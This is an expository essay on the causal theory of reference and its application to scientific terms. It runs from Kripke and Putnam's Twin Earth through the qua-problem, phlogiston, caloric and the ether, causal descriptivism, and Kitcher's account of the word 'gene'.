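A parent can teach a child the word "water" by pointing at a puddle, without defining it in words the child already knows. In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam based the causal theory of reference on cases like this. According to the theory, later speakers inherit a word's referent from the people who introduced it.

### How a name travels

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke describes how a baby's name spreads. The parents name the baby and talk about him to their friends, who mention him to others. Such a chain explains how people who know almost nothing about Richard Feynman can still refer to him, even if they have forgotten who first mentioned him to them.

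The causal chain determines what a name refers to even if the speaker is wrong about the chain. Suppose a man learned the name "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but believes he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Kripke's view, the man refers to the orator, because reference depends on how he actually learned the name rather than how he remembers learning it.

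A causal chain is not enough, however, because the person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. If Kripke hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he has started a new use. Perhaps something similar happened to "Santa Claus", which may go back to a real saint, although children no longer use the name to refer to him. Kripke did not try to list all the conditions, and said he was offering a better picture of reference, not a complete theory.

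According to Raatikainen, many critics misread the causal theory as saying that a word refers to whatever caused people to use it. Kripke's causal chain links later speakers to earlier ones, and he allowed the first speaker to pick out the referent with a description. How a word gets its referent and how speakers pass it on are therefore separate questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

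### Water in 1750

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) applied the theory to words for substances. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H₂O but a liquid with a long formula he shortens to XYZ. XYZ looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water".

In 1750 nobody on either planet knew these formulas. An Earth speaker and a Twin Earth speaker could have had the same thoughts about what they called "water". Yet Putnam held that the first was talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, as their descendants were in 1950. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", and he made the argument at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

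In Putnam's view, the way people explain the word "water" links it to H₂O. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", which means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their hidden nature, and scientists may need a long time to find out. An English speaker of 1750 might have called a glass of XYZ "water", but he would have been mistaken, and chemists later learned to avoid the mistake without changing what the word meant. The explanation also assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call water. If it contained gin, the speaker would withdraw the explanation.

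Putnam adds that speakers can rely on experts. He says that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were the same, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms because other people could tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour, and compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate. But in 1750 no experts could distinguish H₂O from XYZ, so what "water" referred to depended on the liquid itself.

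The Twin Earth argument depends on agreeing that XYZ is not water, and people may not always use "water" that way. *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) presents experiments supporting the view that words for natural kinds follow the causal theory in some conversations and the descriptive theory in others. If so, Putnam was right about some uses of "water" but not all.

### Pointing at a sample or at an effect

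In 1909 Johannsen could point to what genes did, but not to a gene itself, the way one can point to a glass of water. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that the causal theory treats these cases differently. When people start from a sample of a substance or some animals in a cage, they name a kind that includes the sample. When they start from events, such as a set of symptoms, they usually name the kind that includes the causes of those events.

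Putnam used "electricity" as an example of a word whose referent is picked out by its effects. Hoefer and Martí suggest that Benjamin Franklin might have introduced the word for whatever underlies "these phenomena" while pointing to lightning and to the sparks from his kite experiments.

Naming something by its effect relies on a description, such as "whatever causes these sparks", as the descriptive theory says naming does. Kripke accepted that this theory is often right about how a word is introduced, but he denied that the description becomes the word's meaning. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, for example, may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that caused discrepancies in other planets' orbits. He could still have believed that Neptune might have taken a different course and caused no discrepancies. Later astronomers could also use the name without knowing how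 he had introduced it.

### Wrong about almost everything

Naming by effect suits placeholder terms because it requires few beliefs about the cause. Franklin thought electricity was a single fluid, and that a charged body had too much or too little of it. Others believed in two fluids that cancelled each other out. None of these fluids exists. If each theory had defined its own word "electricity", the two sides would not have been disagreeing. On the causal theory, both sides were talking about whatever caused the sparks, which was electric charge, and both were wrong about what it was like.

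Hoefer and Martí make the same point about J. J. Thomson, who would have said that an electron has a definite position at every moment and does not behave like a wave. Physicists now reject both claims, yet they still credit him with discovering the particles they study. Similarly, physicists long thought that having no mass was central to what a neutrino was. When they learned in 1998 that neutrinos have mass, they did not conclude that neutrinos had never existed.

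A defender of the descriptive theory could treat Thomson's true beliefs, such as the electron's constant mass and charge, as the core of his description. Hoefer and Martí doubt that anyone in 1906 would have chosen exactly those beliefs. They also imagine a Thomson who thought that the mass and charge varied and that electrons were not parts of atoms. His description would be right about little more than electrons being negatively charged particles in cathode rays, the glowing beams in his glass tubes. The tubes also contained negatively charged ions, which fit that description too. Hoefer and Martí believe this imaginary Thomson would still have been talking about electrons.

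But the ions are also a problem for the causal theory. If Thomson introduced his word by pointing to the effects in the tube, and the ions contributed to those effects, it is unclear why the word referred only to electrons. Hoefer and Martí accept that what "electron" referred to was somewhat indeterminate in the word's earliest years.

### One tiger, many kinds

The same problem arises when there is a sample to point to. Suppose someone points at a tiger and says that "tiger" will mean anything of the same kind. The animal is also a Siberian tiger, a feline and a mammal. Pointing does not settle which of these kinds the speaker has named, or even whether the word refers to the animal or its stripes. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker must name the animal *as* a member of one kind.

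The easiest solution is to say "this species of animal". The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny accept that whoever introduces a word needs some general term like this. Raatikainen argues that this does not bring back the descriptive theory, because "animal" is far too general to identify tigers, and people who learn the word "tiger" later need not even know that tigers are animals. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) explains that on the causal theory, a term can refer to a kind even if its users' descriptions fit nothing.

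Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, objects to adding a description to the causal link. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we would conclude that cats are not animals. But if "cat" was introduced for a species of animal, we would have to conclude that there are no cats. Reinikainen also asks how "animal" got its referent. If a more general description fixed it, the words in that description needed referents too, and so on without end.

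Reinikainen therefore looks for a solution in the cat itself. A cat's genetic material and ancestry explain why it has whiskers, why it hunts and why these traits occur together. Being a mammal does not explain all of this. He argues that "cat" attaches to the property that explains the other properties the speaker can see, even if the speaker cannot describe it. This gives a good reason why "cat" does not mean "mammal", but a weaker one why "tiger" does not mean "Siberian tiger". Being a Siberian tiger seems to explain everything that being a tiger explains, and also the animal's thick winter coat.

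Reinikainen limits the proposal to observable kinds and says that it does not generally apply to highly theoretical terms such as "electron". If the proposal succeeds, it might explain how a language gets words like "cat" and "water", which people can then use to describe the effects of something unseen.

### Which cause?

The qua-problem is worse for words introduced by their effects, because every effect has many causes. Suppose the people in the office introduce "the Monday bug" for whatever is making twelve of them ill. The causes include a virus, the colleague who brought it to work, and the closed windows that helped it spread. Inside each patient, the immune system also releases chemical signals that raise body temperature, and these cause the fever more directly than the virus does. "The cause of the illness" could describe any of these.

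Some causes also act together at the same point. The sodium doublets require both the electron's spin and the magnetic field the electron encounters as it moves around the nucleus, so "whatever causes the doublets" fits the field as well as the spin.

Le Verrier's description of Neptune avoids this trouble in two ways. It specifies a planet, which excludes most other causes. It also refers to the cause of the difference between the observed orbits and the calculated ones. The Sun influences those orbits far more than Neptune does, but the calculations already included the Sun. Bateson's colleagues narrowed the meaning of "factor" in a similar way, by using it for whatever made two gametes *differ*. In both cases the description narrows the possible causes, and someone must know enough to choose a useful comparison.

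### Stanford and Kitcher's repair

In 2000 the philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a systematic way to narrow the candidates. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes their account in full, and Weber, in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, notes that they applied it to the word "acid". With some familiar acids, it works like this:

1. Choose a range of samples, such as vinegar, hydrochloric acid and dilute sulphuric acid.
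2. Choose some counter-samples, which Stanford and Kitcher call foils, such as water, salt water and lye.
3. List properties that people can recognise and that every sample has. Acids taste sour, turn litmus dye red, and dissolve zinc while giving off gas. Each counter-sample must lack at least one of these. Strong lye also dissolves zinc, for example, but it turns litmus blue.
4. For each property of each sample, consider its total cause, meaning everything that contributes to producing it.
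5. The word refers to all things that have the inner constitution common to these total causes and absent from every counter-sample.

People who introduce the word only have to carry out the first three steps. The last two describe what the word then refers to, which chemists may take centuries to discover. The table lists part of the total cause of each property.

| Property | Part of what produces it |
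|---|---|
| Tastes sour | Hydrogen ions, water, taste cells on the tongue |
| Turns litmus red | Hydrogen ions, water, the dye |
| Dissolves zinc and gives off gas | Hydrogen ions, water, electrons from the zinc |

The tongue, the dye and the zinc each appear only once, and none of them is part of the acid. Water appears every time, but it is also a counter-sample, so we can rule it out too. That leaves the acid's ability to release hydrogen ions (hydrogen atoms that have lost their electron). Water molecules also release a few, so strictly the word refers to substances that release hydrogen ions more readily than water does.

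Speakers can be wrong about this constitution and still refer to acids. Antoine Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, so he named the element from Greek words for "acid-former". He was wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, but his mistake does not affect any of the first three steps, so he was still referring to acids.

An acid may also lack some of the properties on the list. Stearic acid, a waxy substance used in candles, hardly dissolves in water and does not taste sour, but its molecules do give up hydrogen ions to lye, forming soap. Weber reports that Stanford and Kitcher saw such discoveries as a main motivation for causal theories.

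The repair also limits what "tiger" can refer to. The word cannot refer only to Siberian tigers if the samples include a Bengal tiger, and it cannot refer to all felines if the counter-samples include a lion. Similarly, Schloeder explains that atomic number 79 is part of the total causes of gold's softness and of how easily goldsmiths can shape it.

Stanford and Kitcher borrow a good deal from the descriptive theory. Speakers need words such as "sour" and "red" for the properties on their list. Reinikainen quotes Stanford and Kitcher as saying that speakers also rely on a "conjecture" that some underlying property helps to cause everything on the list. Philosophers of science often call such mixed views "causal descriptivism". On these views, a term refers to whatever fits a description of a cause and its effects. Raatikainen thinks the label properly belongs to a different view.

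### More than one common constituent

The conjecture may be false. Stanford and Kitcher conclude that the word refers to nothing if the samples share no suitable constitution. The samples may also share more than one suitable constitution. Schloeder tests causal theories on a discovery that seemed to split one kind into two. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that more than forty distinct substances occupied only ten places in the periodic table. One of them, then called radium G, was chemically inseparable from lead, but its atoms were lighter, with a calculated weight of 206.0 against 207.1 for ordinary lead.

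Chemists could have called radium G a form of lead or a separate element. Soddy spoke both ways, and about ten years passed before chemists generally spoke of isotopes of a single element. Schloeder finds no sign that they argued over what "lead" really meant. He reasons that if the word's earlier meaning had settled the question, there would have been a fact about whether radium G was lead, and scientists should have cared about it. He concludes that the earlier meaning left the question open, and that causal theories wrongly imply otherwise.

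By Stanford and Kitcher's rule, radium G was lead all along. The number of protons in a lead atom contributes to both its density and its chemical behaviour. The weight of the nucleus also affects density but makes almost no difference to chemical reactions, so only the number of protons is common to all the total causes. The lack of argument among chemists is not strong evidence against this conclusion.

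"Acid" is a harder case. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted defined an acid as a substance that gives up a hydrogen ion, while Gilbert Lewis defined it as one that accepts a pair of electrons from another substance. When an acid turns litmus red, a hydrogen ion attaches to the dye by accepting a pair of the dye's electrons, so both definitions fit. But boron trifluoride, which accepts electron pairs and contains no hydrogen, fits only Lewis's definition. The original samples and counter-samples do not settle whether it is an acid, and Schloeder's view that meaning can leave such questions open seems right here. Iikawa and Sasaki's *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* responds to the qua-problem with a descriptive theory that gives a role to relevant future theorists. On such a view, later chemists might help to determine what "acid" refers to now.

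Stanford and Kitcher look for the referent of a word in the internal makeup of its samples, which rules out the tongue and the litmus dye as referents of "acid". But when a word is introduced only as "whatever causes this", there is no sample that must contain the cause. In the office, the virus and the immune signals both contribute to every fever, and both are absent from the healthy colleagues, so comparing the two groups doesn't show which one the word refers to.

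The choice of counter-samples can even exclude the right cause. Suppose a physicist in 1925 had used the doublets of sodium as samples and the single lines in the spectrum of helium as counter-samples. The two electrons in the atoms that produce those single lines have opposite spins, which cancel. But both electrons still have spin, so a rule that requires the cause to be absent from every counter-sample would exclude spin. The physicist would have needed to know that two spins can cancel to see that these helium lines were the wrong comparison.

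## What separates terms that found a referent from terms that did not?

In the early eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl used the word "phlogiston" for something in combustible bodies that he could neither see nor isolate. Johannsen later introduced "gene" in much the same way, for something he knew only by its effects. Chemists used "phlogiston" for most of the eighteenth century to explain real effects, but phlogiston does not exist.

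### Phlogiston, caloric and the ether

Stahl's followers believed that charcoal, oil and metals all contain phlogiston and give it off when they burn. They thought a metal also loses its phlogiston when strong heat turns it into a powder called calx. Smelters can recover the metal by heating the calx with charcoal. Chemists explained this by saying that charcoal is rich in phlogiston and passes it to the calx. They also thought that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air in the jar can absorb only so much phlogiston.

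A metal gains weight when it turns into calx, although it supposedly loses phlogiston. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, notes that chemists commonly explained this away by assuming that phlogiston was lighter than air, which they could not test independently. In 1774 Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed vessel until some of it turned into calx. The vessel weighed the same as before. When he opened it, air rushed in and the weight rose, so the tin must have taken up some of the air inside. By the end of the century, most chemists believed that burning bodies take up oxygen rather than give off phlogiston.

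Lavoisier himself believed in another substance that does not exist. He thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and that nothing can create or destroy. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, compares how bodies were thought to hold caloric to how a sponge holds water. The theory worked well for melting, boiling and thermal expansion. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low because Newton had ignored how a sound wave heats the air it compresses. But in 1798 Count Rumford reported that a blunt drill boring into a cannon produced heat for as long as horses kept turning it. A fluid stored in the metal should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat. Since work can turn into heat and back, heat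 is not a conserved fluid, and physicists came to explain it by the motion of molecules.

The luminiferous ether was proposed as a medium for light. Augustin Fresnel explained the fringes at the edges of shadows by treating light as a wave, and every other wave physicists knew of travelled through a material. His theory implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experiments confirmed this surprising prediction. Fifty years later, James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light consists of electric and magnetic waves, and he too thought they needed an ether.

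If the Earth moves through an ether, light should take slightly longer to make a round trip in some directions than in others. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared two light beams at right angles. They expected a pattern of bright and dark fringes to shift by 0.4 of a fringe as they turned the apparatus, but it shifted by less than 0.02. After Albert Einstein published his theory of relativity in 1905, physicists gradually stopped believing in the ether. They kept Maxwell's electromagnetic field, which needs no material to travel through.

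### Too easy or too hard

If "phlogiston" refers to whatever causes combustion, it refers to oxygen, and Stahl's followers merely had false beliefs about oxygen. The philosopher Berent Enç rejected this conclusion. In a 1976 passage that appears in Borge's *¿Soluciona el descriptivismo causal el problema de la referencia de los términos teóricos?* (2017), he argues that when Lavoisier discovered oxygen, he discovered that phlogiston does not exist. The causal theory makes it hard for any such term to fail to refer, because every effect has some cause. Cummiskey reports that Michael Devitt suggested in conversation that a term names nothing if no *appropriate* aspect of reality prompted its use. This remedy does not help until someone explains which aspects are appropriate.

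Requiring the whole theory to be true for a term to refer is equally unsatisfactory. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit wrongly believed that the electron rotates, and classical geneticists wrongly believed that crossing over cannot divide a gene. If every such belief were part of a term's definition, "spin" and "gene" would have named nothing in their early years, even though physicists and biologists were learning a great deal about both.

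In 1859 Le Verrier, whose calculations had led astronomers to Neptune, reported that Mercury's orbit departed from predictions. Astronomers began to look for a planet near the Sun that would explain the discrepancy, and they called it Vulcan. No such planet exists. Einstein showed in 1915 that the discrepancy comes from the curvature of space and time near the Sun. "Vulcan" does not refer to that curvature, because it was a name for a planet, not for whatever disturbs Mercury.

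### Laudan's list

Scientific realists hold that the best scientific theories are at least approximately true and that the unobserved things they describe exist. They argue that these theories could hardly make such good predictions otherwise. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of once-successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing. Besides phlogiston, caloric and the ether, the list includes the humours of ancient medicine and the vital force of physiology. If those theories succeeded without referring to anything, the success of present theories is weak evidence that their terms refer. A theory whose terms do refer can also be unsuccessful. Lu's *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* gives early atomic theories in chemistry as an example.

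Hardin and Rosenberg (1982), in *In defense of convergent realism*, offered realists two ways to handle terms like "ether". One was to accept that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. The other was to say that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since the field does what physicists wanted the ether to do. But if doing the same job is enough for reference, "phlogiston" again refers to oxygen, and an Aristotelian who thought that stones fall to reach their natural place was referring to gravity.

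Cummiskey suggests that a theory's success supports the existence of the thing it names only if research keeps revealing more about that thing's nature. Ether theories predicted optical effects well but never clarified what the ether was, and caloric theory did not lead to a deeper understanding of caloric. Genes did well by this standard once Morgan's group could map them, and so did spin once physicists knew its angular momentum and magnetic moment. But this sort of progress can be hard to recognise at the time. In the 1870s Maxwell published estimates of the ether's density and stiffness, which could easily have passed for discoveries about its nature.

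### Adding a description to the cause

Putnam recognised that a false description sometimes affects whether a term refers. He proposed that we give past scientists the benefit of the doubt if they would have accepted a reasonable correction to their description. On this view, Bohr's early uses of "electron" referred, because he did later correct his description of the electron. Changing the description of phlogiston into a description of oxygen would not be a reasonable correction. Hao (2026), in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, objects that Putnam never explained what makes a correction reasonable.

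Causal descriptivists try to be more exact by holding that a term refers to the cause of certain effects only if the cause also fits a limited description. Hao adapts an example from Enç to show why the description is necessary. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds his teacup broken. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has some idea of what Snowwhite is like, perhaps from teeth marks on the lettuces. Enç required scientists to describe both the properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is and the mechanism by which it produces its effects.

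In 1980, Robert Nola proposed the weaker requirement that scientists attribute to the thing a causal power to produce certain effects under certain circumstances. For spin, this might be the power to shift an atom's energy up or down in a magnetic field. Nola noticed the peculiar consequence that if the power is part of what gives the term its referent, people could know without any experiment that the thing has it.

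Frederick Kroon also criticised the causal theory in 1985 for making reference too easy. In 1987 he defended a view, likewise called causal descriptivism, in which the description is about the causal chain behind the speaker's own use of a word. A speaker who says "Feynman", for example, would mean roughly the person at the start of the chain through which the speaker got the name. Borge points out that this does not help with "phlogiston", because if the first user introduced the word for whatever causes combustion, the chain still leads back to oxygen.

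Stathis Psillos developed the idea in more detail. In Rivat's reconstruction of his work, a theoretical term refers to a thing if three conditions hold:

1. Scientists introduced the term, or use it, for the cause of certain observed effects.
2. The thing fits the core of the theory's description, which covers only what something must be like to produce those effects in the way the theory claims.
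3. The core captures the properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is and that the theory cannot do without when it explains the effects.

Psillos set out these conditions in 1999. Psillos (2012), in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms*, relaxed the third to allow any stable properties that help to identify the thing and explain its effects. His example was chlorine, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated in 1774 and thought was an acid without phlogiston. Humphry Davy later decided it was an element and gave it its present name. Davy had no doubt that it was Scheele's gas, and on Psillos's view he refined the description of something chemists could already identify.

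Borge replies that a thing of the wrong kind might fit such a description. He imagines a world where chairs grow naturally and both nails and screws are invisible. Scientists infer that "nails" hold the chairs together, and they describe them as solid, long objects with a flat end and a pointed one. Screws actually hold the chairs together, and they fit the description. Borge thinks it would be wrong to say that the scientists' word "nail" refers to screws. The example is less convincing if these scientists have never encountered a nail, since "nail" might then be their word for a screw whose thread they have not yet discovered.

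Serebrinsky and Borge (2021), in *Términos teóricos y teorías híbridas de la referencia*, argue that Psillos's theory is not really mixed. The causal theory relies on a link between a thing and people's use of a word, whereas Psillos's first condition concerns a link between the thing and its effects, so "causes combustion" is just another description of phlogiston. Whether or not the theory is called causal, someone still has to decide which descriptions belong to the core.

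### Reference by halves

Hartry Field suggested in 1973 that a term may refer partly to one thing and partly to another. His example was Newton's "mass". In relativity, the momentum of a body moving at speed *v* is

$$p=\frac{m_0v}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where *m*₀ is its mass at rest and *c* is the speed of light. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true if "mass" means *m*₀ divided by the square root. He also believed that a body's mass does not depend on its motion, which is true if "mass" means *m*₀. At low speeds the two quantities are almost equal, so nothing in Newton's practice could decide between them. Field concluded that the word partially referred to both. A sentence of Newton's about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

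Philip Kitcher argued that the same term can refer to something on one occasion and to nothing on another. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he found "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it supported burning so well by containing no phlogiston, which meant it could absorb a lot of it. As Hao explains, Kitcher holds that the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley meant the gas from his experiment, but to nothing when he meant whatever fits the description "air without phlogiston". Kitcher calls all the ways a community fixes a term's reference the term's "reference potential".

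This lets a historian credit Priestley with isolating oxygen without crediting him with a true theory of it. But the historian must work out what Priestley had in mind each time, and Hao accepts that some of Priestley's statements are ambiguous. Even "phlogiston" may sometimes have had a referent. In the 1780s Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan identified phlogiston with "inflammable air", which is hydrogen. By Kitcher's method, if Kirwan pointed to a jar of this gas and called it phlogiston, he was referring to hydrogen.

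### Psillos's test on phlogiston and spin

To apply Psillos's test to phlogiston, we list its core properties and check whether anything has them all. Electrons are a better candidate than oxygen, the obvious choice. A metal atom loses electrons to oxygen when it becomes part of a calx, and regains them when a smelter heats the calx with charcoal.

| Property of phlogiston | Oxygen | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
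| Metals contain it before they turn into calx | No | Yes |
| A metal loses it on turning into calx | No, the metal takes up oxygen | Yes |
| It passes from the metal into the air | No, it comes from the air | No, it stays in the calx |
| Charcoal restores it to the metal | No, charcoal removes oxygen | Yes |

Electrons lack only the third property, so anyone who left it out of the core could claim that Stahl's followers had been talking about electrons. Ladyman (2011) argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that phlogiston theory partly described the causal structure of the world correctly, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. But the theory used the passage of phlogiston into the air to explain both burning and why a candle goes out in a closed jar. That property belongs in the core if any does, so "phlogiston" fails the test.

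The same test gives a less clear result for spin as Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit understood it.

| Property of spin in 1925 | Do electrons have it? |
|---|---|
| It belongs to the outer electron and not to the atom's core | Yes |
| It has two possible orientations | Yes, in that a measurement gives one of two values |
| Its angular momentum is ħ/2 | Yes |
| Its magnetic moment is one Bohr magneton | Yes, to within about 0.1% |
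| It comes from the electron turning on its axis | Not as a rigid ball |

"Spin" therefore had a referent in 1925 if rotation was not part of the term's core meaning. One reason to leave rotation out is that neither Thomas's calculation of the doublets nor Pauli's later mathematics needed a model of the electron's interior.

Rotation was the central idea of the 1925 letter, which is the reason to include it in the core description of "spin". Psillos counts a property as indispensable if the theory contains no other property that could replace it without contrivance, and in 1925 Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit had nothing else that would give the electron angular momentum. If Ohanian and Sebens are right that something circulates in the electron's field, "spin" may have referred even if its core description included rotation, as long as that description did not specify a rigid ball.

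Psillos faces the same choice with the ether. He thinks "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, because both carry light at a finite speed and store its energy. Steven French objects that Maxwell's ether was also mechanical and made of molecules, while the field is neither. It seems inconsistent to ignore the error about rotation but not the error about molecules.

The description of spin without rotation still picks out a single referent much better than the description of the ether without molecules. The former includes two exact quantities and a definite number of orientations, and one property of the electron fits all of this. The latter is little more than a continuous medium that holds the energy of light. Rivat points out that this might fit very different things, including a background spacetime that contains photons (particles of light).

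### Is the core chosen with hindsight?

Kyle Stanford argues that Psillos chooses the core with hindsight. Psillos knows that physicists kept the field and gave up the molecules, so he can put into the core only what survived. The test will then always agree with present physics, but nobody can use it to find out which present terms refer. Maxwell would have chosen a different core for the ether. He considered the ether indispensable because, he argued, some medium or substance must hold energy while it travels between two bodies.

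Rivat accepts the challenge and explains why it is difficult. We cannot judge by our best current theories, which may also turn out to be mistaken, or by what scientists believe about their own terms. Even if a term seems crucial to an explanation, a later theory may show that the explanation works without it.

Rivat starts from the range of conditions in which a theory makes accurate predictions. He allows a term to refer only to something one can specify within that range. Around 1910, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired charged particles at thin metal foils. A few bounced back, which implied that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. On Rivat's account, "nucleus" referred to this compact centre, and the idea that the nucleus is a single point had no role in fixing the reference, because the particles lacked the energy to probe its interior.

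For some theories, physicists can estimate the range in advance. An effective theory is one that explicitly includes the scale at which it may break down. Galileo's law, for example, states that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate *g*. The effective version allows for small departures from this at greater heights *z*:

$$\frac{d^2z}{dt^2}=-g\left(1+a_1\frac{z}{z_0}+a_2\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^2+\cdots\right)$$

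The length *z*₀ is the scale at which the law fails, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are unknown numbers that physicists usually expect to be around 1 in size. Suppose someone who doesn't know Newton's theory of gravity drops objects from a balloon at 3 kilometres and finds that they accelerate 0.09% more slowly than at the ground. If *a*₁ is about 1 in size, then *z*₀ is about 3,300 kilometres. The correct value is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, so the estimate is off by about a factor of two.

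The corrections also show why a new theory need not change what an old term refers to. At a height of 100 metres, the first correction is only about 0.003%, whatever causes it. Newton attributed it to the distance from the Earth's centre, and Einstein explained gravity by curved spacetime, but neither explanation noticeably changes the prediction for a stone falling from a tower. Rivat concludes that an effective theory's terms are likely to keep their referents if the descriptions that fix those referents apply within the tested range.

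Physicists in Maxwell's time could have applied this rule to the ether. They had good evidence that light behaves like a wave over the distances they could study, but no access to the scale of the ether's molecules. They were therefore entitled to talk about light waves but had no good reason to think that "ether" referred. Similarly, Stahl's followers knew that burning involves some exchange but lacked good evidence of its direction. Rivat would have allowed them a "principle of combustion" that left the direction open.

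Rivat does not discuss spin, but his rule would have helped in 1925. Physicists were using spectra to test ideas about electrons in atoms, while Lorentz's objection concerned the electron as a ball more than ten thousand times smaller than an atom, far too small for the spectra to reveal. Uhlenbeck could have given up the picture of a spinning ball and still used the word "spin" without waiting for Pauli's mathematics.

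But the rule does not clearly exclude rotation, because "it turns" does not specify a size. Rivat also treats the core description as an input to his test, so the test cannot help decide whether "some kind of rotation" belongs in the core description of spin. The rule is most useful as a warning against details that no one has tested, and it works best in physics, where theories have numerical limits. For phlogiston, Rivat has to use a looser notion of range, which includes the substances and reactions that chemists had studied.

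Hao thinks the rule is also too narrow. Priestley succeeded in referring to oxygen, although his theory of why the gas supported breathing was not accurate even within a limited range. Hao therefore proposes that the description should state both the thing's causal properties and how to set up the experimental conditions under which it appears to have them.

Early physicists knew how to build a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks, before they knew how quantum theory would limit their claims about electrons. Their belief that an electron has an exact position and momentum at every moment is false in general, but the tracks are much too thick to reveal the uncertainty that quantum theory requires. Under these conditions, an electron does appear to have both properties, and Hao considers a description that includes the conditions to be exactly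 true. Later speakers do not need to know these details, because on Hao's view the meaning of "electron" is only its referent. Physicists could therefore discover that the "beta particles" from radioactive decay were electrons, although the two terms had come from different experiments.

Scientists have the instructions for an experiment in advance, and people with different theories can follow the same ones. But repeatable experiments alone do not show that a term refers, since phlogiston chemists had them too. Hao answers that no conditions will make a burning body release a substance that causes combustion. That is true, but a chemist in 1750 could not have known it. Charcoal loses nearly all its weight in a fire, so under those conditions something does appear to leave it. Hao needs present-day chemistry and physics to explain why this appearance is misleading while the appearance of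 an electron's position is only approximate.

Stern and Gerlach's experiment has the same difficulty. Their instructions for splitting a beam of silver atoms still work, but repeating the experiment could not have shown them that the magnetism came from spin rather than an orbit. Physicists needed the later experiment with hydrogen and a new theory of the atom to interpret it.

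## Did "gene" keep the same referent when genes turned out to be DNA?

In the simplest history of the gene, biologists learned more and more about one thing. Mendel inferred his "elements" from counts of peas, Johannsen coined the word "gene", Morgan's group placed genes on chromosomes, and Watson and Crick worked out how DNA could copy them. The causal theory of reference fits this history well. On this theory, Mendel picked out a natural kind by its effects, later biologists kept his referent though they changed the word, and molecular biologists discovered what it was, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

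The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes much of the philosophical debate about "gene" as being about how adequate this story is. If the story is right, what Johannsen and Morgan called genes should be the same things biologists call genes now. Benzer's experiments on viruses had already cast doubt on this, because he found that "gene" had covered units of different sizes.

### Three maxims

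Kitcher (1982) argued in *Genes* that each use of a scientific word goes back to an "initiating event", in which somebody either had causal contact with a thing or intended to refer to whatever fits a description. Scientists add new initiating events as they run experiments and write definitions, so he denied that a single naming ceremony usually settles what a word refers to. He called the collection of such events that a community accepts for "gene" the word's reference potential. Two geneticists can therefore use "gene" in the same year to refer to different things, and so can one geneticist on different occasions.

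Which event lies behind a particular use depends on what the speaker intends. Kitcher thinks that scientists try to follow three maxims:

1. Conformity: refer to what other people refer to.
2. Naturalism: refer to natural kinds.
3. Clarity: refer to what you can specify.

A scientist can often follow all three at once, but they can conflict. Suppose a chemist of Lavoisier's time defines an acid as a sour substance that contains oxygen, and then learns that hydrochloric acid contains none. He will drop the definition and go on calling hydrochloric acid an acid if he cares most about Naturalism, or keep the definition and stop calling hydrochloric acid an acid if he cares most about Clarity. Kitcher considers both choices reasonable. Early in a science, when nobody knows what the natural kinds are, researchers may learn faster by sticking to an explicit description, even if they later find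 that it doesn't describe a natural kind.

Speakers rarely say which maxim they are following. Kitcher advises historians to assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires were connected to the world in much the same way as ours, and to choose the interpretation that best explains why he said what he did.

### Which piece of chromosome?

Kitcher partly supports the view that "gene" kept the same referent. He holds that from the beginning, all geneticists, even those who doubted that genes had anything to do with chromosomes, were referring to pieces of chromosome, because those pieces produced the effects that geneticists followed in their crosses. But one can divide a chromosome in many ways, and what "gene" refers to depends on the division.

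In 1913 Sturtevant concluded that the white-eye and eosin-eye mutations of the fruit fly were two forms of one gene, because crossing over did not seem to separate them. He would probably have seen it do so in a large enough sample of flies. Kitcher interprets Sturtevant as using "gene" for a piece of chromosome that crossing over cannot split, which makes his claim false. Sturtevant's mistake gave the word a second way of referring. Later geneticists cited white and eosin as evidence that one gene can vary in several ways, and Kitcher takes them to have meant a longer piece that contained both mutations, which makes their claim true.

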